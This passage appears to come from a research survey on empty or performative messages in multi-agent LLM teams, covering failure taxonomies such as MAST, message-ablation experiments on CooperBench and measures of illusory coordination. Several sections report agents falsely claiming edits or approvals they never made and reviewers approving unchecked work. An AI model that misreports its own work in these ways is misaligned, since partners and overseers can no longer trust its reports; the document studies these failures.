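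Empty messages may also accumulate when a competent agent sends requests to a partner that withholds what was asked for. In normal play, an o3 team sent roughly 1,000 requests and transfers to finish 34 tasks, while a Gemini-2.5-Pro team sent about 500 to finish 161. An unanswered request counts as empty by the tests used here, even if it was sensible to send. These message counts don't include greetings or joint plans, so they can't show whether withholding produces those as well. All eight models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

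### Acknowledgements as evidence of understanding

The view that the messages do useful work draws on research into human conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that a contribution to a conversation has two parts: one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Grounding is the process by which both come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. That standard varies with the purpose, so a telephone number needs more checking than gossip.

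An acknowledgement such as "uh huh" is one form of this evidence, and a repetition can be a stronger one. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a caller gives a house number as forty-nine and the listener repeats it as forty-one, which lets the caller correct the mistake. If the listener had heard correctly, the repetition would have looked redundant in a transcript, but it would still have shown the caller that they could safely go on to the rest of the address.

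An agent might restate its partner's plan to confirm that it has understood it. Suppose A tells B that it will add B's parameter to a function, and B replies by restating the parameter's name and default value. The reply only repeats what A wrote, but A can see from it that B will build on the right version. A judge that credits such a message isn't necessarily wrong.

The same theory also explains why many acknowledgements are unnecessary. If every acceptance needed another acceptance, no exchange could end. Clark and Brennan argue that exchanges end because people rely on other evidence of understanding, above all a relevant next turn. Someone who answers a question correctly has shown that they understood it and doesn't need to say so first. Clark and Brennan also hold that people try to minimise their combined effort. They therefore expect people to acknowledge less in typed conversation,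 where an "okay" is harder to time and may interrupt.

How useful a message is between agents depends largely on what the partner can see. If B's edits appear in a shared file, a correct edit is good evidence that B understood. In Khatua and colleagues' set-up, neither agent can see the other's workspace, so a written reply may be the only evidence available. The useful-work view is therefore most plausible for the systems that the design view criticises.

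An acknowledgement also carries little information if an agent sends it almost every time, whether or not it has understood. As an invented example, suppose agent A thinks there is an 80% chance that agent B has understood a plan. If B writes "understood" 98% of the time when it has and 95% of the time when it hasn't, the message should raise A's estimate only to about 80.5%. If B can restate the plan correctly 90% of the time when it has understood and 10% of the time when it hasn't, a correct restatement should raise the estimate to about 97%.

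An experimenter can test whether an acknowledgement affected its recipient by saving the run just before the message arrives, continuing it many times with the message and many times without it, and comparing what the recipient does next. The repetition is needed because a model may act differently each time even when nothing has changed. Suppose the recipient, A, edits line 40 straight away in 19 of 20 continuations with the message and 19 of 20 without it. The message then made no visible difference to that edit. If A instead waits or asks again in 15 of the 20 continuations without the message, the acknowledgement let it proceed.

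According to the useful-work view, fewer messages are empty than a reader would guess, even under the existing definition. For example, an acknowledgement that lets A proceed isn't empty, because A learns from it that B agrees and uses that information.

The silence test can miss a message's effect if A's next act stays the same but a later one changes. A might rely on the agreement only when it merges the code, for example, so the experimenter should also compare later acts. A change in A's acts also doesn't always mean that the message improved the work. If the prompt tells A never to continue without confirmation, silence will stall the team, so the acknowledgement is needed, but a better protocol would make it unnecessary.

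### What should happen if the judge is removed

Comparing a team trained on a judge's coordination scores with a copy trained only on test results can also help to tell the three rival views apart, but the number of messages the teams sent before training matters. The team trained on test results might send fewer messages merely because messages use up tokens it needs for the work, and that wouldn't show that the judge had caused the other team's messages.

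If agents send poorly chosen messages because they are bad at predicting what a partner needs, removing the judge should make little difference. Both teams should keep sending such messages until they get better at this. Training can probably improve the skill. Zeng and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who found that further training shortened models' messages by up to 26% in a game where one player had to identify what the other was describing.

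The system-design view also predicts that removing the judge alone would change little. Coordination messages should become less frequent when the developer adds a shared task list or a handover protocol, with or without the judge. If a team trained on a judge's scores kept sending status updates after a shared task list had made them redundant, lack of structure would no longer explain them.

If the messages do useful work, training on test results should preserve them, because runs that contain them succeed more often. Without them, agents should make more mistakes or waste time checking what their partners meant. If the messages disappeared and results held steady, those messages would not have been useful, though others might be.

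Removing the coordination judge would not remove all judged reward, because ordinary chat training usually includes preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of reply that people or another model preferred. Shaikh and colleagues measured the effect of this stage on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using preferences supplied by a language model. As optimisation continued, the model placed its acknowledgements less and less where people placed theirs. In emotional-support conversations, the share of its replies that consisted only of acknowledgement rose from 12.1% before this stage to 19.1% after it, compared with 12.9% for people.

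The increase in acknowledgements and their worse placement are what we would expect if preference judgements encouraged empty ones. But the margins of error on the two rates overlap slightly, and after training on human preferences, another set of models used clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements less often on average. The evidence also comes from two-person chat and 2023 models. Still, it shows that preference training can change how often a model gives acknowledgements before it joins a team. Comparing the two rewards can therefore measure only what the coordination judge adds, unless the developer starts both teams from a model that has not yet gone through preference optimisation.

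## What the failure taxonomies record

Recorded runs can help show whether agent teams send empty messages when no judge rewards them. Since 2023, several research groups have classified the failures in such records and counted how often each type occurs. Their taxonomies cover thousands of runs but are meant to explain why tasks fail, and an empty message does not necessarily make a task fail.

### Flake replies and endless thanks

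*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of failures. In the study, two chat agents solved tasks by talking to each other without a person in between. One played a user who gives instructions, and the other played an assistant who replies with solutions. Four problems appeared in preliminary trials. The agents sometimes swapped roles. The assistant sometimes repeated the user's instructions back, or gave "flake replies", which promised "I will do something" without following through. Some pairs also got stuck in endless loops of thanking each other or saying goodbye.

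Apart from the role swaps, these would normally count as performative coordination. The researchers tried to suppress them through the prompt, which required the assistant to begin every answer with "Solution", make it specific, and end by asking for the next request. *Under the Surface* (2024), a study of text produced by language models, later used this format to detect interruptions, which it defined as CAMEL messages without an "Instruction" or "Solution" marker. It found that they often consisted of apologies or unconstructive praise. This method checks only the format, so it misses praise that follows a marker and flags useful messages that lack one.

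The list dates from the GPT-3.5 era and does not report how often each failure occurred. It shows that off-the-shelf chat models exchanged empty courtesies in a system that did not train them on a coordination score.

### How MAST came about

The most widely used taxonomy is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 transcripts from five frameworks for building agent teams. They started without a list of failure types and noted whatever went wrong until further transcripts revealed no new types. This took each expert more than 20 hours because the transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines.

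Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and they did this three times. By the end, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.88 measures agreement among people who had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements over 15 traces, so readers new to the definitions might agree less.

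To label more traces, the researchers gave the definitions and some labelled examples to a language model, OpenAI's o1. It matched the experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance would produce about 74% agreement, which is high because most failures are absent from most traces. The model found about 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about 83% of the failures it reported were ones they had marked too.

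MAST sorts failures into 14 modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Its finished collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. People labelled 210 of them, and the rest have only a model's labels.

The percentages that Cemri and colleagues report for the failure modes add up to 100, so they must be shares of all labels, not of traces. Step repetition, for example, accounts for 15.7% of labels but occurred in 96 of the 100 runs in one batch. The table gives the shares from the third version of the paper (earlier versions differ) beside counts from four batches of 100 programming runs each. ChatDev and MetaGPT are frameworks that imitate a software company, and Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama are the open models that ran in them.

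| Mode | Share of all labels | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
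| Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

### Which of MAST's modes describe empty messages

Step repetition occurs when an agent needlessly repeats a step it has already completed. In a run on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, a planning agent wrote a paragraph about the likely cause twice, word for word. The paragraph was the agent's own reasoning, not a message to a partner, and the label would also apply to an agent that needlessly reran a test. Step repetition overlaps with performative coordination only when the repeated step is a message, such as a second announcement of an unchanged plan. Even then, the repetition is useful if the first announcement is no longer in the partner's context.

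CAMEL's endless loops are closest to a different failure mode, in which agents don't recognise that they should stop. In one run the assistant explained that a maths problem lacked the information needed to solve it, and its partner replied three times with the same request to continue. But Ishfaq and Melo (2026), who re-read some of MAST's labels in *ToMAS*, point out that the partner in these maths runs only executes code. The loop is therefore little evidence of how two language models treat each other.

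A reasoning–action mismatch is a gap between what an agent has worked out and what it does. One agent found a fix for a bug in pylint, a program that checks code, but told the planner only where the relevant function was. The planner thanked it and began to consider how to change the error handling. The message left out the fix, which was the most valuable part, but it wasn't empty, because the planner used the location. A mismatch counts as performative coordination when an agent promises its partner something but doesn't do it, and the partner carries on as it would have anyway, which is the same failure as a flake reply.

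False reports can end up under a different label. In a run on the web framework Flask, an editing agent recorded a change it had never made, and another agent's test then failed because the change was missing. Cemri and colleagues class this as premature termination. If the report prompted the test, it affected another agent's work even though it was false.

The label for ignored input comes closest to the test of whether a partner used what it received. The published example is a math problem about a painter who needs seven hours per room and has seven rooms left. One agent answered 14 hours. It was then asked to review another agent's solution, which gave the correct answer of 49. The agent confirmed the 49, rated its confidence in its feedback at 10 out of 10, and still gave 14 as its final answer. The review looks like careful teamwork, but neither it nor the solution changed the agent's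 answer. The solution was new to the agent and directly relevant, so the exchange fails the test through no fault of the sender.

Information withholding is almost the reverse, because the failure is a message that an agent never sent. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Silence can't be performative, but an agent may send a pleasantry in place of the missing fact. In another Matplotlib run with this label, one agent presented some output as only an example, and the planner thanked it for running the test and supplying the results. The acknowledgement was a sign that the planner had misunderstood, and a partner that read it closely could have corrected the mistake.

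The two verification modes cover checks that agents skipped or did badly. A ChatDev team produced a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but broke down when run because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. A MetaGPT team wrote tests for its own chess program, but the initial tests didn't cover the limits on how pieces other than pawns may move. Inadequate tests are poor work rather than empty talk. An approval from a reviewer that has checked nothing seems closer to empty talk, but it can be worse than an empty message because teams tend to act on approvals. In ChatDev, either of two agents working on a subtask can end it by sending an agreed marker, so an unearned approval can make the other agent stop work.

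These six modes, excluding the one about stopping, make up about 49% of MAST's labels. Most of the published examples show something other than performative coordination, so this figure doesn't estimate how common it is. None of the 14 modes is specifically for empty collaborative messages. The closest label is from Khatua and colleagues, who mark repetitive status messages in their coding agents.

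One of the clearest empty messages in the paper by Cemri and colleagues comes from a successful run. Three agents had to work out how many times a girl must mow the lawn to afford a jacket and shoes. A problem solver reached 17, and so did a coder's program. The problem solver then reported that the two results agreed and added, "Great team work, Agents." The verifier, which had been instructed to wait for both solutions, already had them and submitted 17. The message contained nothing the verifier lacked, though only a rerun without it could prove that it made no difference.

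### Two taxonomies from October 2026

The models in MAST's traces date from 2023 to early 2025. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent acts for a different person or organisation and has its own files and passwords, so it can learn what a partner has only by asking. The researchers tagged the traces automatically, refined the tags by reading the traces, and checked the important tags against logs of each agent's actions. They identified 20 failure modes in four groups, which cover delegation, consistency of records, verification and conduct.

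One of the 20 failure types is delegation without integration, in which an agent asks a partner for something but doesn't use the reply in the task. The agent may also keep asking after the partner has said the item it wants is unavailable. In scenarios where new agents joined the team over time, these requests could spread into loops that never led to a submission.

In the published example, a customer requested a discount, and a coordinating agent asked a legal specialist whether an official legal review existed. The specialist sent back the review's reference number and its conditions, including a 7% cap on price rises at renewal. The coordinator never passed these on to the agent that maintained the customer's record. It contacted that agent only once, to have it look something up, and the final record lacked both the evidence and the conditions. The specialist's answer was empty by this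 report's definition because it was new and relevant but never used, even though the precise question and complete answer make the exchange read like good coordination.

Shekkizhar and colleagues match this mode to MAST's "ignored input" and say that it occurs in teams with and without a shared workspace. They give no count. They limit their claims to which failures occur, because each model ran in the agent software that suited it, and the effects of the model and the software can't be fully separated.

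Two other modes concern messages that claim more than the sender did. In "asserted capability", agents report actions they never took. One specialist in a contract negotiation announced that it had approved and filed the terms, but its lead agent found no record of the approval. The second mode, "no re-check", helps explain why such claims persist. No agent in the traces went back to a source to check a partner's factual claim. An unchecked claim can still influence a partner, so these modes record misplaced trust more often than empty talk.

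The collection also includes a message from a run with a perfect score, in which a coordinator told its partner that it had filed the result and elaborately praised the partner for going to live sources and quoting them. The researchers use the message as an example of a coordinator accepting evidence without checking it. They have no label for the praise, which came too late to affect the answer.

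These newer agents also often said too little. Some lead agents never contacted partners that held documents they needed, and whether lead agents made contact depended heavily on whether the task named those documents. In 46 runs, lead agents using OpenAI's Codex software sent no messages. Anyone who claims that language models always produce too much coordination talk has to explain these silences.

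*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each of these failed debates and proposed three to eight tags for it. Clustering and some manual editing turned the tags into six broad categories with finer labels beneath them. On 200 failed debates that people also labelled, the automatic labels' agreement with the human ones was 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the finer labels, where 1 is full agreement.

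The researchers also sampled 500 debates that ended correctly and had a model label the errors in them without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, as the table shows.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tool or evidence use | 39% | 38% |
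| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery from mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus (a kind of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |

Some of this gap may come from the definitions. A debate that ends with the right answer has usually recovered from its mistakes, so failures to recover are bound to be more common in debates that end with the wrong one. The 91.2% figure is more useful, because it means that finding a communication error in a trace doesn't show that the error damaged the result.

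Most of these labels describe messages with too much influence. When an agent gives up a correct answer because its partners agree on a wrong one, their agreement has changed its behaviour, even if it came with no new evidence. Messages can also have too little influence when a minority starts out right. Such minorities changed the group's final answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%, leaving the correct answer unused, as in the example of the painter.

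### What the labels miss

The labels in these taxonomies apply only when something went wrong, so a greeting that adds a few words and harms nothing isn't counted. The compliments in the two successful runs show that this gap lies in the labels themselves. It would matter less if the researchers had looked only at failed runs and said so. The taxonomies can therefore establish that some kinds of empty message exist, but they can't provide the rate needed for a comparison before and after training.

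The definitions are also shaped by what helps developers repair systems. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a taxonomy of communication faults, observes that a message can arrive readable but with content that is incomplete, out of date or attached to the wrong thing. Developers who want to fix such faults have good reason to sort them by what is wrong with the content. A message that is accurate and on time but that nobody needed has no fault of this kind.

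Language models supplied most of the labels. If judges tend to mistake cooperative wording for cooperation, a model that labels failures may do the same and miss messages that only sound cooperative. The agreement figures don't rule this out, because Cemri and colleagues report agreement for all 14 modes together, and a model could score well overall while doing badly on a mode as rare as information withholding. They also found that some modes with similar symptoms tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and warn that an automatic labeller may confuse their causes.

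Small samples add to the uncertainty. Cemri and colleagues suggest that information withholding is among the most damaging modes, because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. In their comparison, it occurred in 5% of failed ChatDev runs, 5.6% of failed MetaGPT runs and no successful ones. The comparison's percentages fit samples of 20 and 18 failed runs, which would mean one run with withholding in each framework.

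Even a perfectly accurate label would describe a symptom rather than its cause. Cemri and colleagues note that missing information may look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system dropped it from the conversation history. Pitre and colleagues likewise warn against treating labels as explanations of why a system failed. The traces also can't show whether a reward caused the messages, because the teams in these collections ran on ready-made models and nobody compared copies of one team trained on different rewards.

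### MAST's own explanation and the trials on ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues attribute many of the failures they found to system design. They argue that a badly structured organisation can fail even when its members are capable, and that better models alone won't remove all 14 failure modes. The batches in the table above give this some support. With the same model and tasks, 94 of 100 ChatDev runs failed to recognise when to stop, compared with 3 of 100 in MetaGPT. But the model matters too. Replacing Qwen with CodeLlama in ChatDev raised the number of runs with a reasoning–action mismatch from 20 to 93.

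They also attribute misalignment between agents to a weak theory of mind, meaning that agents fail to work out what information others need. They observe these failures even when agents within one framework write to each other in ordinary language, so a standard message format wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

Ishfaq and Melo partly tested this explanation by re-reading traces that carried a misalignment label. They excluded 258 maths traces in which the partner only executed code and so had no beliefs or needs to misjudge. Of 242 traces from other set-ups, 39 (16%) contained a clear case of an agent acting without regard to what its partner knew or intended. In one of them, an agent for the music service Spotify asked its supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor looked up account passwords instead.

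The 39 cases are a minimum, because a trace counted only if it also showed what the better action would have been and yielded a question with a clear answer. Ishfaq and Melo classed all 13 of the ChatDev traces they read as ambiguous, often because a setting that called for a graphical interface could have caused the failure instead. More than two thirds of the clear cases (28) came from MetaGPT with GPT-4o. Weak theory of mind probably accounts for some of the misalignment that MAST records, but the misalignment label alone is poor evidence of it.

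Cemri and colleagues tested their emphasis on design by changing ChatDev while keeping the same model. On 32 programming tasks, the original system succeeded 25.0% of the time. Success rose to 34.4% when they rewrote the agents' role descriptions so that only a superior could end a conversation and the tester had to look for unusual cases. In a separate trial, success rose from the original 25.0% to 40.6% when they changed the workflow from a single pass to a loop that ran until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

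With 32 tasks, those percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes. If the tasks in each trial were independent samples, the margin of error on the larger gain would be about 23 points either way, so the gains could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the original system already scored 89.6%, and the changed versions scored 90.3% and 91.5%. Among similar changes to a team of agents for maths problems, better prompts raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while a new division into three roles clearly helped only with GPT-4o.

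MAST's automatic failure labels became less frequent after both kinds of change, especially after the workflow changes. This fits the view that better structure removes some failures even when the rewards stay the same. It doesn't show that the agents sent fewer empty messages, because none of the labels covered them.

The trial of new role descriptions might have shown whether appeals to collaborate encourage agents to send greetings and thanks. Every ChatDev agent's original prompt included the statement that the agent and its partner "share a common interest in collaborating", a phrase that also appears in CAMEL's prompts. The rewritten descriptions omit the phrase and specify what each agent has to produce and to whom it reports. If such appeals do have this effect, the new transcripts should contain fewer greetings and thanks, which anyone with both sets of transcripts could check by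 counting them.

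## Whether the messages change what agents do

Failure labels describe what happened in a run, but only message ablation can show what the agents would have done without a message. In a large ablation experiment, pairs of coding agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. For most of the models tested, the messages reduced conflicts between the two agents' edits, but the pairs solved no more tasks than pairs that couldn't exchange messages.

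### Signalling and listening

Researchers met this problem before agents could write sentences. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) studied small neural networks that learned to exchange symbols while playing simple games. They distinguished two properties of communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or on what it does next. Its partner shows positive listening if a message changes what the partner does. For a receiver that has observed o, this means that for at least one action a,

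P(a | o, the message) ≠ P(a | o, no message).

An agent's messages can predict its own actions without affecting its partner's. In some of the games, the messages predicted the agent's next move because one network produced both, but the partner played the same way regardless of the message. A language model also writes its messages and edits from the same context, so its progress reports can describe its work accurately even if no partner acts on them.

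Message ablation directly tests for listening, which corresponds to the stronger sense of "used" in the second test for an empty message. Deleting one message shows what that message did. Blocking the channel for a whole run is simpler and works on hundreds of tasks, but it measures only the combined effect of everything the agents wrote. If one message prevents a conflict and another misleads the partner, their effects may cancel out. Agents that can't talk may also work differently from the start, for example by making smaller edits.

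The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. A message may change which lines the partner edits without changing whether the finished program works. A study that records only success would miss this effect.

### Coding pairs with and without a channel

Khatua and colleagues blocked the message channel in CooperBench, where two agents each add one feature to the same code. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Eight of the researchers wrote the features and their tests, starting from changes by real developers. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. For every pool of features, the researchers also wrote one solution that contains all of them and passes all the tests, so every task can be solved. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents who ignore each other will often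 make incompatible changes.

Each agent saw only its own feature and could take up to 100 actions. In the solo condition, one agent built both features. In the condition without messages, two agents worked the same way but had no messaging tool. The table gives the share of tasks in which both features passed their tests, calculated from the published counts for solo agents.

| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages | Share of the pair's steps spent on messages |
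|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 6.2% |

Khatua and colleagues report a success rate of about 25% for the GPT-5 and Claude pairs, roughly half that of a single agent. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, but that trial did not test agents without messages.

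Messages did not significantly change any model's success rate. Across all five models, pairs solved 17.1% of tasks with messages and 17.6% without. If the two conditions were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 alone and about 2 for the five models together. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from messages, but not one of a point or two.

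The messages did affect the agents' work, significantly reducing merge conflicts for every model except Qwen3-Coder. This didn't raise success, partly because of how the researchers combined the two agents' work. They first tried an ordinary merge. If the result didn't pass the tests, they tried a union merge, which keeps both agents' lines where the two versions conflict, and then a small model trained to clean up trivial conflicts.

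After the ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, a gain of 6.5 points. After the union merge, the figures were 26.6% and 26.7%. Claude pairs with messages went from 4.5 points ahead of those without to 2 points behind. The agents had used messages to avoid collisions that the union merge could repair afterwards by keeping both versions. A team without such a program would have gained from the same messages. The messages therefore changed what the agents did, even though the scores after the union merge show no benefit.

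The timing of a plan seems to matter too. Khatua and colleagues found conflicts in 29.4% of runs where the first turn contained a plan and in 51.5% of the others. This comparison doesn't come from an ablation, so some of the difference may reflect the model or the task. Agents may find it easier to plan in the first turn when the boundary between two features is obvious, and such features would conflict less even without an early plan.

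Planning, questions and updates each accounted for nearly a third of the communication steps. A judge searched the conversations for repetition, unanswered questions and false claims. It found repetition in 37.1% of the Claude pairs' conversations and 5.1% of the GPT-5 pairs'. MiniMax pairs had the highest rate of unanswered or vaguely answered questions, at 21.3% of conversations. These rates are probably underestimates, because the judge could give each conversation only one label and needed at least two quotations as evidence.

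GPT-5 pairs had cleaner conversations, but they solved the same share of tasks with the channel open or closed. This suggests that repetition was not the main reason talking didn't help. Cutting repeated updates would save steps, but these results give little reason to expect that agents would finish more features.

### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues argue that the benefit is missing because agents are good at spatial coordination but neglect semantic coordination. Agents coordinate spatially when they agree on which lines each will edit, and semantically when they agree on what the code should do, such as what a setting's default value is.

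The main example comes from Jinja2, a library that fills in templates for web pages and other documents. Two agents each had to add one option to a function that groups items. One option controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as the same group, and the other reversed the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines at the top of the function.

The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about files, line numbers and who would edit what. In one, the first agent correctly said that its option should be off by default, to match an existing filter. This information was new to the second agent and directly relevant to its work. The second agent nevertheless later reported a version of the function with the option on, and neither agent noticed the contradiction. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, this was signalling without listening.

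The agents' prompt may account for some of this. It included instructions to share exact line ranges early, divide files into sections that don't overlap, and send a final status update before stopping, so an agent that wrote at length about line numbers was following the prompt. The prompt also contained repeated warnings about merge conflicts, but no instruction to agree on default values or on how the two features should behave together.

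The required final update is also a likely source of empty messages, because it often reports finished work, which a partner that has also finished can no longer use. Khatua and colleagues found that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, and they take this as evidence that its wording isn't the main problem. But the revisions they describe concerned line ranges, merge conflicts and status updates. A prompt that asked the agents to agree on how their code should behave would better test whether they can't coordinate on meaning or weren't told to.

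The researchers defined ten symptoms of failure and had GPT-5 label the failed runs. Human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 sampled cases. The percentages for the symptoms add up to 99.9, so each run presumably counts once, under its main symptom.

| Symptom | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | 33.2% | Both agents build the same thing, and one version overwrites details of the other |
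| Divergent architecture | 29.7% | The agents choose incompatible designs, which may still merge without a conflict |
| Repetition | 14.7% | Long status messages add little new information |
| Unresponsiveness | 8.7% | An agent doesn't answer a direct question or request |
| Unverifiable claims | 4.3% | An agent reports a change or decision that its partner can't check |
| Broken commitment | 3.7% | An agent reports a promised change that is missing from the merged code |
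| Dependency access | 1.7% | No agent warns that the combined parts may fail to load together |
| Placeholder misuse | 1.5% | The agents agree on a place to connect their work but apply the agreement differently |
| Parameter flow | 1.3% | One agent builds on an outdated version of something its partner is changing |
| Timing dependency | 1.1% | The agents agree on an order of operations that doesn't survive the merge |

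In the published example of repetition, an agent reported twice that it had added a certain type to the same six lines of a file. The 14.7% figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often successful pairs repeated themselves or whether repetition caused the failures.

Work overlap and divergent architecture together account for almost 63% of the failures, and agents often discussed the problem that caused them to fail. In one run, an agent warned its partner that their changes would conflict if both added the same section of a file. The partner said it would add the complete section anyway, including its own version of the first agent's work. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

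The researchers read 50 failed runs themselves to find the reasons behind the symptoms. They attributed 42% to expectation, meaning that an agent had clearly described its work but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. Another 32% came from commitments that agents didn't keep or that partners couldn't check. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as an unanswered question about which approach to take.

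The most common cause in this sample is that the receiver ignores a useful message. The ranking of causes could change in a larger sample, since with 50 runs the margin of error on the 42% is about 14 points. If the ranking holds, training the sender to write better messages would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that dealing with users may teach models to distrust claims they can't verify. That caution is sensible with users, but it would make an agent a poor teammate when its partner works in a separate copy of the code, because the agent can't verify anything the partner reports. The examples of misplaced trust in other agent teams are evidence against this hypothesis as a general explanation.

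### Human pairs and a newer model

Khatua and colleagues address whether splitting a small programming job between two workers is a bad idea, whoever does it, in the version of their work for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved about three out of ten. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models still failed roughly half the time as a pair, so weak programming doesn't explain the failures.

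The human result supports the missing-skill view, because people with the same restrictions coordinated successfully. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that models "do not use [language] for social action". But the comparison doesn't show which of the developers' messages made the difference. People also have habits from years of working on shared projects, so the developers may have anticipated each other's designs without discussing them.

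The gap between pairs and single agents is smaller for a newer model. CooperBench (2026) reports in its May 2026 results that one GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of the tasks, while two agents sharing code through the version-control system git solved 51%. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so the pair may not be worse. The agents ran in different software from the January experiment and could fetch each other's code, so the smaller gap can't be credited to the model alone.

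Access to the partner's code created a new problem. In 32% of the pairs, both agents ended up with identical changes. CooperBench describes how the agents kept pulling in each other's work until both had the solution to one feature and had lost the other. These agents responded strongly to their partners, but in a way that made their results worse.

A third arrangement, in which a lead agent and a member agent shared a task list and a scratchpad, did better than either, solving 61% of the tasks. The lead combined the two agents' work, reran the tests and submitted a single result. It typically spent more than two minutes on this after the member had finished, about as long as the member's whole job. The team's advantage may therefore come from this extra integration work rather than from anything the agents told each other.

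### Right answers from teams that don't work together

A team may succeed because one strong model solved the problem alone while the others talked. *Beyond Task Success* guards against this in its cooking game. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) looks for the same problem in teams that answer exam-style questions, and calls it illusory coordination, meaning high accuracy despite poor collaboration.

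The researchers studied adaptive systems, in which a program uses a few dozen training questions to search for a good set of agent roles and links between agents. The links determine whose output each agent receives. They then gave teams tuned for one subject questions from another. A team tuned for legal questions answered 41.8% of science questions correctly, slightly more than the 38.9% of a team tuned for science, but its agents no longer followed their roles. In other runs, an agent assigned to check an answer ignored the work it received and solved the problem from scratch.

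To measure such breakdowns, So and colleagues turn texts into embeddings and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Their first measure, Role Alignment, is defined for agent i as

R_i = S1 × (1 − S2),

where S1 is the similarity between the agent's role description and its output, and S2 is the average similarity between its output and those of the other agents. An agent scores well if it writes about what its role covers and doesn't sound like its teammates. With S1 at 0.6, for example, the score is 0.48 if S2 is 0.2 and falls to 0.18 if S2 is 0.7.

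The second measure, Connection Significance, concerns the messages an agent receives. Every incoming message x gets a weight

α_x = exp(sim(x, y)) / sum of exp(sim(z, y)) over all inputs z,

where y is the agent's output, sim is cosine similarity, and the inputs z include the messages, the agent's role description and the question itself. A judge then rates each message as useful (s = +1) or not (s = −1), and the agent's score is

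O_i = sum of α_x × s_x over the incoming messages.

A score near zero is supposed to mean that the messages had little net effect. A clearly positive score should mean that they were influential and useful, and a negative score that they were influential but unhelpful.

So and colleagues checked how closely the two measures track accuracy. They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the measures, giving a team either the links or the roles from teams tuned for other subjects and changing nothing else. The table shows the results for AgentDropout, a method that starts with many links and removes those that seem redundant.

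| Question set | Correlation of accuracy with Role Alignment | Correlation of accuracy with Connection Significance | Change with foreign links (points) | Change with foreign roles (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD (law) | −0.007 | 0.0002 | −0.62 | −15.24 |
| COM² (detective puzzles) | −0.035 | 0.045 | +2.78 | −13.40 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 0.003 | 0.123 | −5.36 | −9.96 |
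| SciBench (science) | 0.084 | −0.039 | −0.21 | −8.61 |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 0.113 | −0.081 | −2.54 | −12.16 |
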